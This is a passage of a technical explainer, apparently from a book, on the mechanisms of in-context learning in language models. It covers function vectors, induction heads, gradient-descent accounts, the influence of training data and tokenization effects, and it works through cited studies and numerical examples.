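Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran a model on many few-shot prompts for one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task. They repeated this for every head and averaged the effects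 over many tasks. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 most influential of 448 heads and added up their average outputs for a given task to get that task's function vector.

To test it, they added the vector to the model's internal state at the last token of a new question, about a third of the way through the layers. The results below are averages over six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising a word, naming countries' capitals, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals.

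| Model (accuracy in %) | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The tests included only questions that the model could answer with ten proper examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of its few-shot success that the vector restored, not its accuracy on all questions. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J normally mentioned tulips and windmills, but with the country-capital vector it continued with Amsterdam.

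Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the whole internal state at one position instead of selecting heads. A prompt might be "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy question. They saved the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer, then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replacing the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. The second run contained no examples, and the saved vector came from a different question, so information about the task had to come from the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

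Todd and colleagues also tried an averaged internal state, but it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. They added the average to the existing state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state and searched for the best layer in each model. The tasks also differed, so the results do not contradict each other.

The vector can even override examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising letters, the model capitalised 77% of the time. In the pair of tasks with the strongest effect, out of three, the model performed the vector's task 95% of the time.

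A function vector does not seem to contain the answer. Todd and colleagues found that it lost most of its effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that later computation has to act on it. They could also convert the vector into a probability distribution over words. The vector for plurals gave plural nouns, but vectors rebuilt from only the 100 most probable words usually worked badly. For antonyms, the rebuilt vector's accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Some vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item of a list" and "capital of the first country", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", gave a vector for the capital of the last country. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-J with ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for French translation, where the combined vector was right 6%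 of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-J with ten examples.

These results support Reynolds and McDonell's view that demonstrations often locate a task the model has already learned. One vector cannot hold the capitals of the world or a French vocabulary, so it must activate something in the weights. But the tasks were simple and familiar, and Hendel and colleagues used tasks with one-token answers. The experiments do not show that a single vector could carry a new mapping, such as the one LLaMA-2 learned to tell two strangers' writing styles apart.

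It is also unclear how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the preceding demonstrations, but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood. Function vectors are still used in research. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses them to test whether a model can handle negated sentences it has not seen.

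All these vectors come from demonstrations, and an instruction may not produce the same ones. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that instructions and demonstrations can reach similar accuracy through different internal representations. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two prompts work the same way. Studying vectors taken from examples may also reveal little about how a model follows an instruction.

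### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Induction heads and function vectors are two proposed explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction, using repeated random tokens, and for its contribution to function vectors, using Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% on each score were mostly different heads, with no overlap in seven models. Still, heads that ranked high on one score tended to rank fairly high on the other.

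Because of this correlation, removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind of head while keeping the top heads of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy considerably. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered it about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

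The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because they are scored on how much they help with few-shot tasks, while induction heads are scored on copying random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by selecting heads on some tasks and testing them on others, but a head chosen for its effect on word tasks still has an advantage on new word tasks.

They also repeated Olsson and colleagues' comparison of loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads use repeated names and phrases to predict later text, but producing an antonym on request requires the model to work out the task.

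Induction heads may still be important during training. In the seven Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had first behaved like induction heads, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

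### Does the model run gradient descent on the examples?

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer does something equivalent with the examples in its context, within a single forward pass.

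Their starting point was linear regression. Each example is an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ, and a linear model M should predict y as Mx. If M starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error over N examples, with step size η, gives

M = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and so the prediction for a new input x is

Mx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the softmax computes Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q), a sum of values weighted by how well each key matches the query. If the values are the outputs yᵢ, the keys are the inputs xᵢ and the query is x, this is the same sum apart from the constant η/N, which another weight matrix can supply. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with the new input 3. With η/N = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". (The step size was chosen to suit these numbers.)

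The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on random regression problems, and its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. They expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but hypothesised that language models use similar mechanisms. The account is disputed even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

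Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to extending the claim to language models. von Oswald and colleagues had trained and tested their networks on sequences of regression examples. Language models train on ordinary text and develop the ability to use examples without being explicitly trained to do so. Even if some weights can implement gradient descent, training on text may not find them.

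Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This difference doesn't rule out the same computation in real models. As von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices need to match, so matrices with few zeros could also do it.

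Changing the order of the examples tests more directly whether prompting works like gradient descent. Gradient descent on the average error of all examples ignores their order, whereas language models are often sensitive to it. Methods that update the weights after each example can also depend on order, so this difference does not rule out all forms of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues put the same eight news examples in ten different orders and compared LLaMA-7B's predictions from a prompt with those after fine-tuning by gradient descent and two common variants. Prompting and fine-tuning differed in their sensitivity to order, and in further tests they also changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

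### A context as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result that applies to ordinary attention and any prompt. They showed that a transformer block reading a context gives the same output as it would without that context but with different weights in its feed-forward step.

The proof is short. Let a be the attention output at the question's last token when the examples are absent, and a + d the output when they are present. The feed-forward step first multiplies this vector by a matrix W. We want a change D to the matrix that has the same effect as the examples:

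(W + D)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Da = Wd. One solution, provided a is not zero, is

D = W d aᵀ / |a|²

because aᵀa = |a|², so that Da = Wd(aᵀa) / |a|² = Wd. The matrix D has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here Wd. Of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, it is the smallest by the sum of squared entries.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), with a = (2, 0) and d = (1, 1). Then Wd = (3, 1), and D has the rows (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Both W(a + d) and (W + D)a equal (5, 1).

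Real blocks also add the attention output to their result, bypassing the feed-forward step, so an exact match requires adding d to a bias (a constant vector) as well. Dherin and colleagues compare this second change to function vectors and task vectors, which are also added to the internal state. They extended the proof to a stack of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

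The identity holds for any d, including one produced by a misleading prompt, by random text or by a network with untrained weights, so D is not necessarily what the model has learned from the examples. The identity would hold even for a model that got worse with every example. It also holds for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which tend to be worse at in-context learning (GINC was an exception), so it cannot by itself explain why transformers are good at it.

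D also depends on the question. Both a and d change with the token being processed, so each token requires its own matrix, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions. The network never computes D. To find it, a researcher must first run the model with the examples and measure how they change the attention output. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single fixed matrix to up to 100 questions about the same context, and it worked approximately for new questions, but they tested this in a one-layer model trained on regression.

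They also rewrote the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. As they acknowledge, this follows algebraically from adding up the changes. Any sequence of changes G₁, G₂ and so on can be written as gradient steps if the error function can change at each step, since a linear function with slope −G always works. A learning algorithm would need an error function that measures success at the task and stays the same from example to example.

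The better evidence for learning is therefore experimental. In a transformer pretrained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit changes with actual fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate, and the changes pointed in similar directions. This is evidence about networks trained for regression, but they did not repeat the comparison on a language model trained on text, the case Shen and colleagues had questioned.

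## How the training data shape what a prompt can bring out

Base models develop in-context learning from ordinary text, so something about that text must make it more likely to emerge. The training data also affect how well a prompt works for particular content. For example, with the same style of prompt, a model may multiply by 24 far more reliably than by 23.

### Bursts and rare items

Text is "bursty", meaning that a word such as an unusual surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur twenty times in one. Its word frequencies also have a long tail, with a few very common words and many rare ones. A model's weights hold little information about a rare name, but earlier sentences in the document may hold a lot. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether these properties lead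 to in-context learning.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on images instead of text. The images came from Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training. In some sequences, called bursty, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times, so the model could either copy its label from the context or remember it from training. Another character also appeared three times, so always giving the most frequent label would not work. The remaining sequences contained random characters.

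To find out which method a model used, the researchers gave it two tests. In the first, the model saw four drawings of each of two new characters, with one character randomly assigned the label 0 and the other 1. It could learn these labels only from the context, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the second, the model had to give the usual label of a familiar character that did not appear in the context. This required information stored in the weights, and a random guess had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being right.

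Training on more bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened recall from the weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. So did other changes that made labels harder to memorise, such as giving a character several possible labels but using only one in each sequence.

Language models can do both, however. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one network by making some characters much more common than others, according to Zipf's law:

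p(character of rank r) ∝ 1 / r^α

With an exponent α of 0, all characters are equally common. With α = 1 and the 12,800 characters used in this experiment (including rotated and mirrored versions), the formula gives the ten most common characters about 29% of all appearances. At this value, the model memorized the common characters but never the rare ones, and it could still learn new characters from the context. With much higher exponents, in-context learning disappeared. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

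The researchers changed the data and kept the network the same, so this is causal evidence, but only about small networks and labelled images. Architecture also mattered, since LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks stayed at chance on the in-context test. LSTMs had beaten transformers on GINC, perhaps because its prompts used concepts from the training data, while the image test required the network to connect a new character with a label.

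### How many tasks a model has to see

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression, where tasks can be counted exactly, to find out how many tasks a transformer must be trained on before it can solve new ones. Each task was a vector w of eight numbers, and each sequence gave up to 16 examples of an input x with the output w · x plus noise. The researchers varied M, the number of different vectors in the training data.

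The best possible predictions depend on which tasks could come up. If only the M training tasks can, the model should average their vectors and weight each one by how well it fits the examples:

weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. This is the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, with the training tasks as the concepts. If any vector can come up, the model should use ridge regression, which fits the examples directly and pulls the result slightly towards zero:

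w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the training data contained only the tasks "keep the number" (w = 1) and "change its sign" (w = −1), and the prompt gives two examples of doubling, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for the first task and 45 for the second, so nearly all the weight goes to "keep the number", and the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. Ridge regression gives w = 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7, which is closer to the correct answer of 6.

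With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and its error on the training tasks was slightly higher than the best possible. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model towards the weighted average when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

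Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference on the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning, because their transformer solved tasks from outside that distribution. The theorem by Xie and colleagues does not cover such tasks. The threshold number of pretraining tasks doesn't apply to language models, because it was only about 2,900 for a smaller network, it rose with the number of layers, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages.

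### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up, with only bursty sequences, but trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, even as the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the model slowly got better at recalling labels from its weights. Memorising the labels was not obviously necessary, because the model could have solved every training sequence by copying from the context.

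Training on more characters slowed the decline of in-context learning, as did a Zipf exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. Deeper networks did not keep the ability any better. Replacing the images with token vectors from LLaMA models produced the same rise and fall, but faster. A moderate penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning for as long as the experiments ran, but these networks memorized few labels or none.

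Singh and colleagues suspect that in-context learning and recall from the weights compete for space in the network's internal vectors. Wider vectors slowed the decline of in-context learning. When the training data could be solved by only one of the two methods, however, extra width consistently helped only recall from the weights. This suggests that width reduces the competition and does not improve in-context learning itself. They did not test large language models. Researchers had not seen the same loss in those models, possibly in part because text has a long tail of rare words.

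### A memorising and a generalising predictor

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues brought these findings together in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They trained transformers on regression, on labelling items, and on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn given earlier draws. In all three settings, the models' predictions mostly lay between those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor uses only the D tasks in the training data, while the generalising predictor uses every task the same source could have produced. For regression, these are the weighted average and ridge regression, respectively.

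Their formula for a model's prediction is

prediction = s · memorising + (1 − s) · generalising, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

and the balance between the two depends on

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. C is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimated this by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence from training builds up (this α is unrelated to the Zipf exponent), and a third constant adjusts the complexities that go into C.

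Early in training, N is small and C dominates, so the model generalises. Later the loss term takes over and the model memorises, which is the decline that Singh and colleagues saw. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, because it has to store all of them, and they reduce its advantage in loss. The switch happens when η = 0, that is, after

N* = (C / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

steps. Take α = 0.5, which makes the outer exponent 2. If additional tasks double C and halve ΔL, the fraction becomes four times as large and the switch comes 16 times later. In experiments of limited length, such a delay can look like a fixed threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks their urn models drifted slowly towards memorising, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had described. If ΔL becomes small enough, though, the switch may be so late that it never matters.

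With three constants fitted in each setting, the predicted balance correlated with the measured one at 0.98 or higher. But the researchers chose settings with only two serious candidate strategies, and a language model may use many more. The effect of network size is also unclear. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorising in this study, whereas Singh and colleagues found that wider internal vectors slowed the loss of in-context learning.

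### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In the image experiments, the models stored only common characters in their weights. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for a similar pattern in arithmetic. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public dataset used to train GPT-J, and asked the model to add or multiply two numbers, the first below 100 and the second up to 50. The gap in the table is the model's accuracy when the first number was among the most common 10% minus its accuracy when the first number was among the rarest 10%.

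| Task for GPT-J | Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Addition written with "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Addition written with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. In the last two rows, the model had to infer from the demonstrations that "#" meant "plus". More demonstrations raised its accuracy, but mostly on common numbers, so the gap between common and rare numbers widened.

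Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the gap in accuracy. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply, which could produce a gap even if frequency had no effect. The gap also did not appear in every task. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with 16 demonstrations GPT-J converted both common and rare numbers perfectly.

### Facts and the documents behind them

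The evidence of cause is better for facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. The count is rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

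On a second dataset, people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once on a full training dataset and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which shows that the documents themselves matter. Removing the documents changed little for questions that had few, but the model trained on the full dataset had answered most of those questions wrongly, so accuracy had little room to fall.

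Larger models knew more rare facts, but progress was slow. Extending the trend for BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate should not be taken literally. In a 2026 review of this research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia report that larger scale has improved average performance but failures on rare knowledge persist.

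### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A model might also have learned a procedure only in its usual form. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the rules of 11 tasks, including two-digit addition, which was done in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, a carry stands for nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47, one adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, writes 3 and carries 1, and then adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 83, whereas in base 10 it is 82. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, or chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

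A model that ignored the new rule would also fail, so Wu and colleagues added a simple check that it understood the rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the given base. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The models therefore had some general skill and were not merely reciting, but part of their success depended on the usual conditions.

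In this experiment, the researchers changed the rule themselves, so the change caused the drop. The experiment does not establish that the usual rule works better because it appears more often in the training data. A habit of carrying at ten could interfere with base 9 whether the model learned it from many examples or from a few very influential ones.

### Ciphers and improbable answers

Language models learn to predict internet text, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected this to affect accuracy even on tasks with exactly one right answer. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the answer is probable as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable.

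A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The word "Well" becomes "Jryy" with a shift of 13 and "Iqxx" with a shift of 12. The steps for decoding the first letter are the same in both cases:

| Shift | Coded letter | Position | Subtract the shift | Add 26 if below 1 | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | J | 10 | −3 | 23 | W |
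| 12 | I | 9 | −3 | 23 | W |

A program that can decode a message whose letters have been shifted 13 places in the alphabet can also decode one with a shift of 12. But a shift of 13, known as rot-13, is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

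The wrong answer starts with the right letter, its first four words have the right lengths, and the fourth word is correct. The model seems to have decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with plausible English. If decoding favours the right word over another by 20 to 1, but the right word is 100 times less likely in ordinary text, the other word ends up five times as likely. If decoding were exact, the likelihood of the text would make no difference.

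GPT-4's accuracy on larger sets of items fits this explanation.

| Task for GPT-4 | What differed | Common or probable (%) | Rare or improbable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the rules | 42 | 23 |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21 | 11 |

The lower three rows are closer to a controlled experiment than the first, because the rule stayed the same and the researchers chose the text. Improbable text may still differ in other ways, such as how the tokenizer splits it. Comparisons between common and rare rules are harder to interpret, because rot-13 is more common but may also be easier to learn. Two shifts of 13 add up to 26 and restore the original message, so the same procedure encodes and decodes it.

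These results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 should show a smaller gap between the two shifts, because they can write out the position of each letter, and subtracting 12 is no harder than subtracting 13. They can also break a multiplication by 23 into smaller, more familiar ones. Written steps are less certain to remove the bias toward more probable answers, because the model still has to turn the letters into words. They should help much less with rare facts, such as a poet's birthplace, because the model can't calculate them.

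### A fact in the context and the same fact in the weights

A prompt can supply a missing fact. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones, and were even more accurate on the rare ones, as people had been. Adding three paragraphs found by a standard search program also helped, most of all with rare facts, although the program found the right passage somewhat less often for those facts.

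Another limitation of facts in the weights is that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 made up names and descriptions for the experiment, and the researchers paired them at random so that pretraining could not have taught the models the connection, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After fine-tuning on such sentences, a model given the description first was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

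Training on this sentence raises the probability of the film title after the name. Answering the reverse question depends on the probability of the name after the title, which the training step need not change. If the sentence is in the context, the model no longer has to get the fact from its weights. Because the name comes before the title, the vectors at the title's tokens can include information about the name, which attention heads in later layers could retrieve.

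Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, which they attribute to Zipf's law. That would make sense if rare facts appear so seldom that the text never states them in the other direction. To fix this, they trained on every text both forwards and reversed, while keeping strings such as names intact. This did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

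The training objective also affects what a prompt can bring out. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, which was trained to fill in missing passages, and 0% for Llama. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone proves little. But changing Llama's fine-tuning method raised its accuracy by about 70 points, which is much stronger evidence that the objective is one of the causes.

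*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared context and training more directly by giving models the same information either in the context or through fine-tuning. The information came from new datasets whose facts were absent from pretraining. In some cases, the models generalised better from the context. The difference between the two sources remained in models tested in 2025, though fine-tuning on a small dataset is not the same as training on a fact many times in pretraining.

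The study also found a way to transfer some of the advantage to fine-tuning, which is to add inferences that a model draws from information in its context to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation on the new datasets and on other benchmarks. For the invented film, a model could read the original sentence, write "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", and then be trained on both sentences.

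## How tokens, reading order and context length affect the answer

Information in the context helps only if the model can use it. A transformer receives text as tokens, processes each token using only the ones before it, and often has to find a short relevant passage among thousands of others. Any of these can make the model fail at a task it could otherwise do.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

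If "straw" and "berry" are tokens, the network receives "strawberry" as two vectors, neither of which is a list of letters. A model can learn from spelling lists, rhymes and typing errors that "berry" contains two r's, but it has to learn each token's spelling separately. To count the r's in "strawberry", it must recall the letters of both tokens and add up the matches. If the prompt spells the word as "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter is normally its own token, and the model only has to count matching tokens.

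In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) mention earlier findings that separating letters helped models sort words by their second letter, and that larger models had less trouble with spelling. A model with a programming tool can also write a short program that counts the letters in a word. It doesn't need to recall the spelling, because copying the word's tokens into the program also copies its letters.

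Numbers cause similar problems. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters, adds the most common neighbouring pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. This handles numbers inconsistently, so GPT-3's tokenizer has tokens for some three-digit strings but not others. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Commas within a number change the grouping, because no token contains both digits and a comma.

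| | Digit groups without commas | Digit groups with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

With commas, each group in the sum is the total of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Without commas, the first groups of the two numbers add up to 1182, and a carry from the next pair makes this 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 moves into the second token and the later groups shift by one digit.

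Singh and Strouse gave the models 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, along with eight demonstrations in the same format. Writing the numbers with commas raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4's March 2023 version from 84.4% to 98.9%. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and "#" in the same places worked about as well, so the gain probably doesn't depend on numbers with commas being more familiar from training. It probably doesn't come from the added tokens either, though these give the model more computation before it finishes the answer, because separators after every third digit from the left added just as many tokens without the benefit.

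The errors also fit the explanation. On a larger set of problems, when the numbers had no commas and the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, the digit that moves into the second token, was wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect. When the sum was as long as one of the numbers, the digit groups lined up and commas made little difference.

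A prompt can also get the model to regroup the digits itself. When the demonstrations rewrote the problem with commas before solving it, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the prompt already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less. GPT-3.5 could therefore convert the numbers, but it did not do so within a forward pass. Reasoning models can rewrite a problem without being shown how, so commas in the prompt should make less difference for them.

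The grouping is a design choice, not a property of transformers. Llama 1 and 2, PaLM and Mistral use one token per digit, which avoids the misalignment but uses more tokens per number. Singh and Strouse point out that a proper comparison would require training the same network on the same data with different tokenizers, which would be too expensive for academic researchers. They suspect that networks that read bytes without a tokenizer have biases of their own. Training can partly compensate for a poor grouping, since the gap was smaller in GPT-4's June 2023 version, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. A model that uses a calculator doesn't need to do the addition itself.

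### Material that comes before the question

Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Because of the mask, the network processes the names without any information from the question. In symbols, the vector at position i of a prompt with n tokens is

hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ)

so the vectors for the names would be exactly the same if the question asked for the 7th name or the longest one. At the question, attention can retrieve information from these vectors, but only what the network has already put there. If the software sends the whole prompt twice, the vector for the same token in the second copy is

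hₙ₊ᵢ = f(x₁, …, xₙ, x₁, …, xᵢ)

which can depend on the question as well as the complete list. The network can then mark the 25th name as relevant when it reaches it for the second time.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested whether repeating the prompt improves accuracy in seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used five public benchmarks and two tasks of their own, and gave the multiple-choice questions both with the question first and with the options first, for a total of 70 combinations of model and test. When they told the models not to reason, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 combinations and significantly lowered it in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce about seven significant differences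 at most, roughly half of them losses.

The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. They were also large on two tasks designed to show the effect. On the task with 50 names, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%, and a third copy often helped further. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra tokens alone were not the cause. Repetition did not make the answers longer, and because a network can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, response times rose only for Claude models with very long inputs.

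Repetition helped much less when the researchers asked the models to think step by step. Of 28 combinations, five improved, one got worse and 22 showed no significant difference. A model that reasons in writing often starts by restating the request, so it already has a second copy of the important parts after the question. This result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length, but Leviathan and colleagues observe that such models often learn to repeat parts of the request, so repetition should add little for them too.

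Repeating only the question works less reliably. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested placing the question both before and after the material. In one task, the model had to find a random identifier in a list and return the identifier paired with it. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-context version was as low as 45.6% when the question appeared once, depending on the position of the right pair, and 100% when it appeared twice. Repeating the question made little difference when the models had to answer questions from several documents. Knowing the identifier in advance makes it easier to find in the list, but recognising the relevant document may not have been the main difficulty in the question-answering task.

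The mask is also a design choice. The encoder, the first half of the 2017 transformer, had no such mask, so every word in the source sentence could affect the vector of every other word. Most language models use only the decoder half because they can then learn from predicting every token of a training text, and the software can reuse the vectors of earlier tokens as it adds new ones.

### Position and competition for attention

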